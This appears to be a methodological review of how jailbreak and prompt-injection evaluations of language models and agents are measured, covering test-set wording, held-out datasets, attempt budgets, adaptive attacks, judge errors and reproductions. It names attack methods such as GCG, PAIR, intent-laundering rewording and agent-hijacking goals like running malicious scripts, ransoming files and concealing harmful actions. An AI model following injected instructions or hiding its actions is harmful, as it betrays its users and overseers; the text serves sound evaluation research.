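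Requests also differ in how obviously harmful they sound. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on openly alarming expressions that real attackers have little reason to use. Removing those expressions while keeping the intent and details changed the study's findings about model safety on both datasets and on StrongREJECT. When used as a jailbreak method, this rewording succeeded on 90% to 100% of requests. This suggests that a low ASR on the original wording can reflect a model's reaction to certain words, but it doesn't show how often ordinary malicious users succeed, because the rewording is itself an attack. Sensitivity to wording could also explain why AdvBench went from the lowest ASR to the highest in *JailBound*, though that study did not test this.

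HarmBench requests seem to vary more than AdvBench requests in how dangerous they sound. Bayoumi and colleagues first built a defence that used a classifier to select which prompts to protect. The classifier labelled 116 of their 300 HarmBench requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on that version. The same design might have scored very well on a set where every request sounded dangerous.

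Test sets also differ in whether their requests have answers that can be checked. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) examined jailbreak datasets in which most items ask for a procedure that someone could carry out. A response may comply in tone but give steps that would not work. When the study counted only valid instructions, it reclassified a substantial share of recorded successes as failures. A test set with many how-to requests is therefore more likely to overcount successful attacks than one that asks for, say, insulting text, where the text itself is the harm.

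Comparisons between categories within one set have a similar weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of requests across categories, so a model may face easy requests about adult content and hard ones about hate speech. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked whether different benchmarks rank models similarly within a category. They found that in only four of ten categories, rankings agreed more between benchmarks on the same harm than between different harms within one benchmark. Agreement between benchmarks was relatively strong for fraud and adult content but weak for privacy, political campaigning and hate, where people disagree more about what counts as harmful.

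Beyer and colleagues recommend that jailbreak sets include only content that most or all developers prohibit. They note that even AdvBench, which is meant to contain only such content, includes questions about drug-related conduct that is legal in some places. Their rule would make comparisons between companies' models fairer, but it would exclude contested categories, so a developer would still need its own test for those parts of its policy.

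### Overlap between training and test data

Training and test data can overlap even without any shared requests, because many sets repeat a few patterns. Beyer and colleagues describe about 20 prompts in the HarmfulQA set that have the form "How can I use cultural studies to" followed by a harmful aim. A model that learns to refuse that phrase will pass all of them but could still answer a differently worded question with the same aim.

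A defence's training data and the test set can also overlap in the replies that attacks try to produce. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with a sentence supplied by the dataset, and nearly all of these sentences start with "Sure, here". If the defence's training data used the same opening, the model may have learned mainly to avoid those words. Attacks that aim for them will then fail more often, although the model might still comply in other words.

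Beyer and colleagues tested this with one harmless request, for a blog post about a programming library. They measured the probability each model assigned to a reply that opened in the HarmBench style. Several models with extra safety training, including Circuit Breaker, CAT and LLM-LAT, gave it an extremely low probability. Because the request was harmless, refusing harm can't be the reason. Similar replies in the training data are a more likely reason, although one request is a small basis for a general claim.

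Mazeika and colleagues introduced the defence R2D2 with HarmBench. They trained it against GCG, an attack that searches for strings of characters that lead the model to produce a target sentence. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2 also resists other attacks that pursue the same target sentences, such as AutoDAN, fairly well, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language and relies much less on a fixed target. A study that used only GCG and AutoDAN would miss this weakness, so its score would overstate R2D2's robustness.

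Scores for prompt-injection filters also depend on the test set. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100.0% accuracy for its detector on a randomly selected tenth of the data, which the researchers had set aside for testing. The prompts came from shared templates, so the test items looked like the training items. When the researchers instead withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5% (±3.3 points between runs).

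### Tests that hold out whole datasets

A stricter check leaves an entire dataset out of training and tests the classifier on it. Fomin did this for each dataset in turn and compared the results with the usual procedure, in which training and test items come from the same sources. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with the usual procedure and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. On three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

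Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison of accuracy.

| Dataset | Rest of the dataset used in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little, but four of the six drops are over 16 points. Scores were near-perfect under the usual procedure but differed widely between datasets when Fomin held the datasets out. The probe then caught 90.8% of AdvBench requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests. The higher figure is consistent with AdvBench's wording being easy to recognise. Results also depended on the language model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent,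 a set of attacks on agents, while one on the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Fomin suspects that classifiers partly learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Of the 17 datasets in this analysis, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of those datasets also reveals whether the prompt is malicious. For example, prompts from Enron that look like office emails are nearly all harmless. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Yet removing 14 features that seemed to be such shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop.

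The drop could be smaller or larger in real use. Holding out one dataset is too easy a test if the training data includes another built in the same way, and too harsh if the held-out dataset is unlike anything users send. Standard datasets differ in purpose. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes one of direct injections, one of instructions hidden in documents, one of role-play jailbreaks and one of harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. ProtectAI designed its detector for injections, so catching 0% of the direct harmful requests in Fomin's collection is a less serious failure than catching 8% of indirect injections. A test on held-out data also doesn't measure how well a filter works against an attacker who studies it and writes prompts to avoid it.

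### Conversations and languages

Beyer and colleagues point out that most jailbreak sets consist of short, single requests in English. A real attacker can continue the conversation after a refusal. Bayoumi and colleagues simulated this by giving a second language model up to ten turns to obtain each of 300 HarmBench behaviours. The ASR on Qwen2.5-7B rose as follows.

| Defence | One fixed prompt | Conversation of up to ten turns |
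|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Self-reminder (a note about safety after the user's message) | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Spotlighting (marks the user's text as data) | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered (both of these, plus a check of the response) | 9.7% | 45.0% |

On Qwen, the defences ranked in the same order in single-request and conversation tests, but on Llama-3.1-8B, which of two defences was stronger depended on the kind of test. The rise in attack success on Qwen may come mostly from having more attempts rather than from conversation itself. In a sample of 100 behaviours, an attacker that could not see the model's replies still succeeded on 70 against undefended Qwen and on 41 against the layered defence. A fair comparison between single requests and conversations has to allow the same number of attempts in both.

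Models learn some safety behaviour separately for each language, so a model that scores well in English may not do so in other languages, and translating a request is a known way to get past refusals. Judges are also less reliable outside English. Nguyen and colleagues measured an average ASR of 96.0% for attacks in languages with little training data when they searched responses for set phrases, but 2.7% when a language model graded the same kind of attack. The phrase search probably missed refusals in other languages, and some responses may have been useless without being refusals. A high ASR in a less common language is therefore weak evidence of danger until someone who reads the language has checked the responses.

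Translating an English test set word for word is not always the right way to compare languages. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where a company would need one definition for English and French but different test items for each. Beyer and colleagues see practical obstacles to this, because researchers must know the languages and not all models support the same ones.

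### Agent tasks

For AI agents, a test item combines a task from the user with an injection that tries to make the agent do something else. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) showed how much an average over such items can hide. CAISI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test with four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking.

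Five of the attackers' goals had an average success rate of 57%, but the individual rates varied widely. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often and could do serious damage. Stealing and deleting a user's files to demand a ransom worked less often but would also be very harmful. Another goal was to send an innocuous email. An agent that resisted only the email would have a better average than one that resisted nothing, but would be little safer in practice.

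CAISI also developed new attacks with the UK AI Security Institute, using some of the user tasks in the workspace environment. On other tasks in that environment, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. In this case, the low success rate had been due to the choice of attack, and the agent's environment offered little protection.

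Later results also suggest that the attacker's goal often matters more than the user's task. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in documents for industrial tasks such as procurement and quality control. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of injections succeeded, and task averages ranged from 59.0% to 70.4%. Success rates varied much more between particular combinations of task and goal. In predictive maintenance, which uses data to anticipate machine faults, 97% of attempts to falsify information succeeded, but only 27% of attempts to suppress it did. In quality control, 78% of suppression attempts succeeded. Tasks with similar averages can therefore be vulnerable to different attacks.

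*BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a similar difference for agents that browse the web. It tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts on each. Some injections were meant only to alter the agent's answer, and others to make it change something in an application. Against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the attacks achieved 40.57% of the first kind of goal and 7.90% of the second. Against Kimi K2, they achieved 97.00% and 91.41%. The overall success rate against Sonnet was 30.66%, which implies that about 30% of the tasks had goals of the second kind. An even mix would have widened the gap between the two agents, because the rate against Sonnet would have been about 24%, while the rate against Kimi would have fallen by less than 2 points.

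Changing the environment can alter rankings even when the type of injection stays the same. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) ran seven models in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The next table shows how often injections with a harmful goal close to the user's own task succeeded on the first attempt, as a share of the cases in which the agent reached the injected text.

| Model | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
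|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.7% | 10.1% |

The rank correlation between the AgentDojo and AgentDyn columns is only 0.5. Meta-SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, ranked in the middle in AgentDojo but had the worst rate in AgentDyn. Judging by the percentages, AgentDyn had only about 100 cases per model, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but Meta-SecAlign's rise from 2.2% to 12.6% is unlikely to be. With fixed injection goals unrelated to this closeness, all seven models had first-attempt rates below 5% in both environments, so a researcher who used only those goals would have seen little difference between the models.

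It is harder to say which feature of a task makes an agent vulnerable. *INFUSE* (2026) collected 26,220 runs of undefended agents and averaged the results for each task. But the tasks differed in difficulty, in the number of models with results (12 to 19), and in which attacks were possible, since some attacks need an entry point, such as a document or a tool, that not every task provides. *INFUSE* therefore treats its links between task features and success rates as descriptive.

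In a large public competition, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models in tool-use, coding and computer-use scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. These rates are not comparable with CAISI's 57%, because they count individual attempts by people who were still experimenting, and an attempt succeeded only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and concealed it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that some families of attack worked across many scenarios and models, so a defence that blocks them might improve scores in several environments at once.

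### Larger samples and more realistic ones

A larger sample from the same source would not remove any of these differences. The Mosscap test in Fomin's study had 27,728 prompts, which gives its 99.5% accuracy a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. Accuracy was still 20 points lower when the probe had not trained on Mosscap.

More realistic sampling would help with some of the causes. Chouldechova and colleagues note that comparing kinds of harm becomes meaningful if the test requests follow the same distribution as those a deployed system receives. Beyer and colleagues suggest using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Such a sample would include ordinary wording, several languages and conversations of different lengths, in roughly the proportions of real use. Someone would still have to check which requests break a stated policy, since real users also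 ask harmless questions that sound harmful.

A developer can train on a published sample of real conversations as easily as on AdvBench, so realistic items would not prevent overlap with training data. Preventing overlap requires items the developer has not seen, such as the regular new releases that Beyer and colleagues propose. Records of ordinary use also contain few determined attackers and would give very little weight to rare events such as the ransom attack in CAISI's test. For agents in particular, a success rate for each type of goal is more useful than one average, even if the mix of goals is realistic.

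## Differences in attack effort and scoring

Two research groups can test the same model on the same requests and still get scores that differ by tens of points, because one group attacked harder or used a looser definition of a successful attack. If the groups also used different test sets or defences, readers may wrongly attribute the difference to those.

### Number of attempts

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. All of $K$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

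$$1-(1-p)^K$$

When each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success ($p$ = 1%), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392, although the model is equally robust to each attempt in both cases.

Unequal numbers of attempts can make the better of two defences look worse. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of attempts against defence A and on 20% against defence B. A paper that allows 20 attempts per request would report an ASR of 64% for A, while a paper that allows one would report 20% for B.

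The figure of 392 attempts comes from the study described earlier, which reported 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses from Llama 2 13B Chat under each of 49 settings. GCG produced 500 candidate prompts for each request, but the study tested only one response to the last prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 prompts had worked.

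An earlier study concluded that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. The attack success rate (ASR) for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

These two measures can diverge because requests differ in difficulty. A single-attempt ASR of 10% could mean that every request has a 10% chance of success, or that one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. After 49 attempts, the ASR would be over 99% in the first case and still 10% in the second. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none, which barely changes the average success rate but greatly raises the chance of at least one success in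 49 attempts. Converting a published single-attempt score into a many-attempt score therefore requires the results for each request.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts alone. They sent each of the 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The original baseline, which sent each unchanged request only once, had reached 31%, so much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra attempts.

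The 83% is a poor estimate of how unsafe the model is because many of the 160 requests are harmless. It is still a useful baseline because the 17 jailbreaks were tested on the same requests, although the judges were not identical.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, sampling 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 AdvBench requests. A language-model judge found no successes when the model answered each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when it answered 100 times. In an informal check by hand, the share of requests with at least one success in 100 answers was about 42%.

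### Shared budgets

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, each limited to the same number of calls to the target model. The next table shows the results for two of them on 200 HarmBench requests. TAP uses a second language model to revise its prompts, while Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of each request.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, 5 calls | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 calls | GPT-4o, 100 calls |
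|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% | 85.0% |
| Best-of-N | 43.5% | 96.0% | 54.5% |

On Llama, TAP leads by 34 requests after 5 calls, a gap too large to be chance. Best-of-N leads by nine requests after 100 calls, which could be chance, so the evidence that TAP loses its lead is stronger than the evidence that Best-of-N overtakes it. On GPT-4o, TAP still leads by 30 points after 100 calls, so a larger budget does not put Best-of-N ahead on every model.

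Nguyen and colleagues found a bigger reversal on the model Vicuna-7B. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64%, against 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story. When they allowed DeepInception five responses per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, DeepInception's score rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. Cutting the searches also reduced the rewriting attack's starting points, so this result does not isolate the effect of the number of attempts.

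He and colleagues counted calls to the target because every attack without access to the model's internals has to make them, anyone can count them, and companies limit them. Repeated suspicious requests can get an account suspended. But attacks with equal numbers of calls can have very different costs. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites requests and nests them in other tasks, had the highest average ASR, 98.7%, and needed only 3.9 calls to the target per request because it called its own rewriting model many times first. Calls to the target would matter most to a company that blocks users after a few suspicious requests, but someone estimating the price of an attack would also count the rewriting.

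The choice of budget can also make an attack look less efficient than it is. Beyer and colleagues point out that researchers usually run GCG with its default number of steps, which makes it seem very compute-intensive, although it reaches a substantial ASR with far fewer steps. They recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate.

### Stronger and adaptive attacks

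Extra attempts help little if an attack is badly suited to the defence. Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which indicates how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Some defences hide the gradient, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no useful gradient, without making the classifier much harder to fool. Attacks that rely on the gradient then fail, and the defence looks more robust than it is.

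In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on hidden gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits set in each defence's own paper. Accuracy under attack fell to 9% or less for six of the seven defences, and to zero for four of those. Adversarial training did not rely on hidden gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

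Researchers who proposed defences then began testing them with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose original papers had tried such attacks. They found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

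*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. They have no settings to tune for each defence, so a researcher can't weaken the test by choosing them badly. One of the four, Square Attack, does not use gradients, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, adversarial accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models.

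Croce and Hein give an example of how easily the standard attack could fail. A classifier assigns a number to each class and picks the class with the highest. Multiplying all these numbers by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can make the gradient the attack relies on so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The attack was ineffective against one published CIFAR-10 model for this reason. When Croce and Hein divided that model's numbers by a constant, the same attack estimated its robustness much more accurately.

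Weak attacks overstate the robustness of some defences more than others. Croce and Hein also compared a well-tuned version of the standard attack with one of AutoAttack's components on 43 models. Average adversarial accuracy fell from 54.84% to 48.53%, a much smaller drop than some individual defences showed when AutoAttack replaced their original tests. A weak attack can therefore change the ranking of defences, and it most inflates the scores of those that happen to obstruct it.

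Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, which is consistent with the conclusion that adaptive attacks need human work. A 2025 re-test of twelve language-model defences with adaptive attacks again found most to be much weaker than their published scores suggested.

An attack can also be unusually strong against the model researchers developed it on. Maple and colleagues therefore exclude from the MLCommons results any model used to create or tune the attacks. One tested system had nonetheless been used this way for one attack, which supplied about an eleventh of the system's results. They calculated that removing this attack could lower the system's rate of unsafe responses, $R$, by at most $(1-R)/10$, or 8 percentage points if $R$ were 20%. They concluded that the system's overall grade would stay the same.

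### Settings and implementation errors

The next table breaks down the experiment introduced earlier, in which Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The filter removes attack strings that a user could not type.

| Conversation template | Filter on attack strings | Numerical precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Recommended by Meta | From a common GCG program | 16-bit | 78% |
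| Recommended by Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Recommended by Meta | Allows unusual characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Recommended by Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

A paper that tested an undefended model with the first version and a defended model with the fifth could report a fall from 85% to 71% even if the defence did nothing.

With 100 requests, each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so chance could explain most of the differences between neighbouring rows. The 14-point range probably also overstates the typical effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of five results. But chance can't plausibly explain the 30-point drop after the system message was removed.

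Programming errors can have effects of similar size. Llama 2 normally begins its responses with a space. If a researcher leaves this space out of the target opening, GCG has to make the model start its response in an unusual way. Beyer and colleagues measured an ASR of 91% on 100 requests with the space and 63% without it. A researcher could easily miss this error, because the program still runs and the space does not show in the printed response. Any defence tested with the faulty version would seem stronger than it is.

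When an attack's settings are uncertain, Maple and colleagues try its documented options and keep those with the highest attack success rate (ASR) across the tested models. Even so, they could not always reproduce the rates in the original papers. They test every model against the same demanding version of each attack, but their success rates will usually be higher than in a paper that used the default settings.

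### How judge errors change a score

Let $a$ be the true attack success rate for single responses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share $a$ of the responses, so the judge correctly flags a share $\text{TPR}\cdot a$ of all responses. It wrongly flags a further $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$. The expected score is the sum:

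$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot a+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

The next table works through the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues of two equally safe systems, using 1,000 responses from each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Real successes flagged | 380 | 450 |
| Failures flagged | 80 | 150 |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

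The judge labels 800 of the 1,000 responses correctly for both systems, so readers could not detect the problem from a paper that reported only the judge's overall accuracy of 80%.

False positives matter most for strong defences, because nearly all attacks fail and the judge can wrongly count any of those failures as a success. If 2% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge detects 90% of successes but also flags 5% of failures, the expected score is 6.7% and almost three-quarters of the recorded successes are errors. A perfect defence would still have an expected score of 5% with this judge.

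Judge errors can also look like a difference between datasets, because HarmBench and StrongREJECT each come with their own judge. Suppose a model's true ASR is 20% on two sets of requests. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would give an expected score of 22% on one set, while a judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 25% would give 39% on the other. A reader comparing the scores might conclude that the second set is much harder to defend against.

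### Correcting for judge errors

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat a=\frac{\text{measured ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For system A, this gives $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)=0.5$, and for system B, $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)=0.5$. Both corrected scores equal the true rate of 50%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for tests that use language models as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way.

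Researchers have to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from a sample of responses labelled by people, which adds uncertainty. Suppose a test of system A has 100 requests, and people label another 50 real successes and 50 failures. Correcting the score removes the bias but raises the standard error from about 5 points to about 11, so a labelled sample this small is not enough to establish which of two systems with similar scores is more robust.

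The correction becomes unstable when the TPR is only slightly higher than the FPR. If they differ by 10 points, an error of 2 points in the measured ASR becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one. The formula gives a negative rate if the measured ASR is below the estimated FPR.

Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on another, as researchers might do to save work, can be worse than no correction. In the example above, applying system A's error rates to system B gives a corrected score of $(0.60-0.16)/0.60$, or 73%. The two systems are equally safe, but this correction widens the gap between their scores from 14 points to 23.

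Fiedler found a real case in which correcting two models' scores in the same way led to a confident choice of the wrong model. The test used biology exam questions rather than harmful requests. For one of the two judges, the difference between TPR and FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. This result is evidence about the correction method, not about how often jailbreak judges have such uneven errors.

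The formula also assumes one response per request. When an attacker has many attempts, a single false positive makes the whole request count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1% of failures, independently each time, would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 responses, even if every response were harmless. Such errors could account for part of the rise in success rates with repeated sampling, including the 83% figure above and Best-of-N's later lead over TAP.

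### Disagreements between judges

Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5,269,564 responses, produced by 10 attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower attack success rates than HarmBench's. The gap varied, with differences of up to 25 points for specific attacks and up to 24 points across models, so the choice of judge can affect rankings. Even four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model had clearly different gaps. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so they couldn't determine which judge was more accurate.

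The most extreme disagreement, mentioned earlier, is over translated requests. Nguyen and colleagues found it when they tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the responses in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a trained classifier, and the third uses the language model Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's written criteria. The table shows four of the attacks, each tested on 150 combinations of request and model.

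| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier but last under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier's scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal but gives the attacker nothing new. The Qwen3 judge gave DeepInception a much higher score than the classifier did, so it was not simply the strictest of the three.

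Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs or test for statistical significance. Chance can't explain a fall from 144 successes to 4 on the same 150 combinations, but it could explain many of the smaller differences in their results. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels for this task. The same model also generated the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first in its scoring, so the scores may favour that attack.

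Changing the judge did not alter the order of the three models in this study. Vicuna had the highest average ASR under all three methods, Qwen3-8B came second and Llama 2 had the lowest. The differences between the models were large, which may be why the order stayed the same. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another jailbreak study in which the order did change. A judge based on fixed rules gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

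### Checks against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from several attacks and models. StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged all of them as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. HarmBench's classifier was correct about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified requests, and up to 58% of the time on those from a larger Gemma model.

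The sample left out every response that StrongREJECT's judge had labelled safe, including the many plain refusals that other judges would also recognise. The figures therefore do not mean that the judges are nearly useless on all responses. They show how judges perform on responses that at least one judge labelled harmful, but these are the responses that raise an ASR, especially for attacks that generate thousands and need only one to count as a success.

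Best-of-N is such an attack. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each score by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. This correction can only lower a score, because nobody labelled the responses that the first judge marked safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request rather than stopping at the first, so that one false positive matters less.

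The share of flagged responses that are truly harmful depends heavily on the judge. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a blind human check of 500 responses. On one small Qwen model, people confirmed 14% of the successes flagged by the Granite judge and 79% of those flagged by HarmBench's classifier. They confirmed 88% of the responses that both judges flagged and found harm in 3% of those that both passed.

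Requiring two judges to agree helped in that test, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that combining judges did not solve the problem. Its four judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The findings may differ because its responses had all already misled or convinced another judge, which made them harder to judge than a typical sample.

Human labels also depend on what researchers ask people to look for. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jailbreak studies whose definitions of success include not refusing, answering the question, giving harmful content and breaking a particular company's policy. In its own set of 330 human-labelled responses, an attack succeeded only if the response answered the original request completely and clearly. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful, even when the instructions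 were incomplete or would not work. A response that gave half of a faulty procedure would therefore count as a failure in *JailMeter* and a success in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

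## Attempts to reproduce published scores

An outsider can check a published score by rerunning the original researchers' code on their data, rebuilding the program from the paper's description, or testing the paper's claim on a fresh set of requests or a different model. The Association for Computing Machinery calls a successful rerun "reproducibility" and a successful rebuild "replicability". In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) adopt these definitions but note that other researchers use the two words in contradictory ways.

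A successful rerun shows that the published code produces the published score, but it also repeats any mistake in that code. The missing space described earlier, which made the GCG attack look weaker than it is, would have the same effect in every rerun. A rebuild is less likely to contain the same mistake, so a matching score is better evidence that the method works as described. If the scores don't match, the original claim may be wrong, the paper may have left out a detail, or the new program may have a bug.

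Only a test on new data shows whether a result holds more widely. A low score on new data doesn't mean the original score was wrong. Fomin's probe, for example, scored much lower on some datasets when it hadn't been trained on them, but its higher scores after training on them were also correct.

### Thirty rebuilt jailbreaks

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks. One agent read the paper and wrote a plan, another wrote the program, and a third compared the program with the plan and asked for corrections. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. The agents could also read the original researchers' code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

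Fang and colleagues then tested each attack with the dataset, target model and attack settings from its own paper, and with the same judge where possible. If a paper reported several results, they chose the one for the newest GPT model in its main table. The next table shows eight of the 30 attacks, including the largest differences in each direction.

| Attack | Target model | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Difference (points) |
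|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | GPT-4o | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 42.0% | +0.4 |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 86.0% | −8.0 |
| SCP | GPT-4 | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Across all 30 attacks, the rebuilt score averaged 0.26 points higher than the published one. This is close to zero partly because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Fang and colleagues report a mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, of 5.7 points. The scores in their table give 5.9, because three of the printed differences don't match the scores beside them. Half of the rebuilt scores were within about 4 points of the published ones, and six differed by more than 10.

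### How much the close match shows

The average of +0.26 is not very precise. The 30 differences have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so their mean has a standard error of 1.5 and a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +3.

The repair procedure also raised the average. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the published figure, a second kind of AI agent looked for the cause and patched the program. Fang and colleagues kept the patch only if the score did not fall. They used the procedure on six attacks, whose average shortfall shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the average difference for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points.

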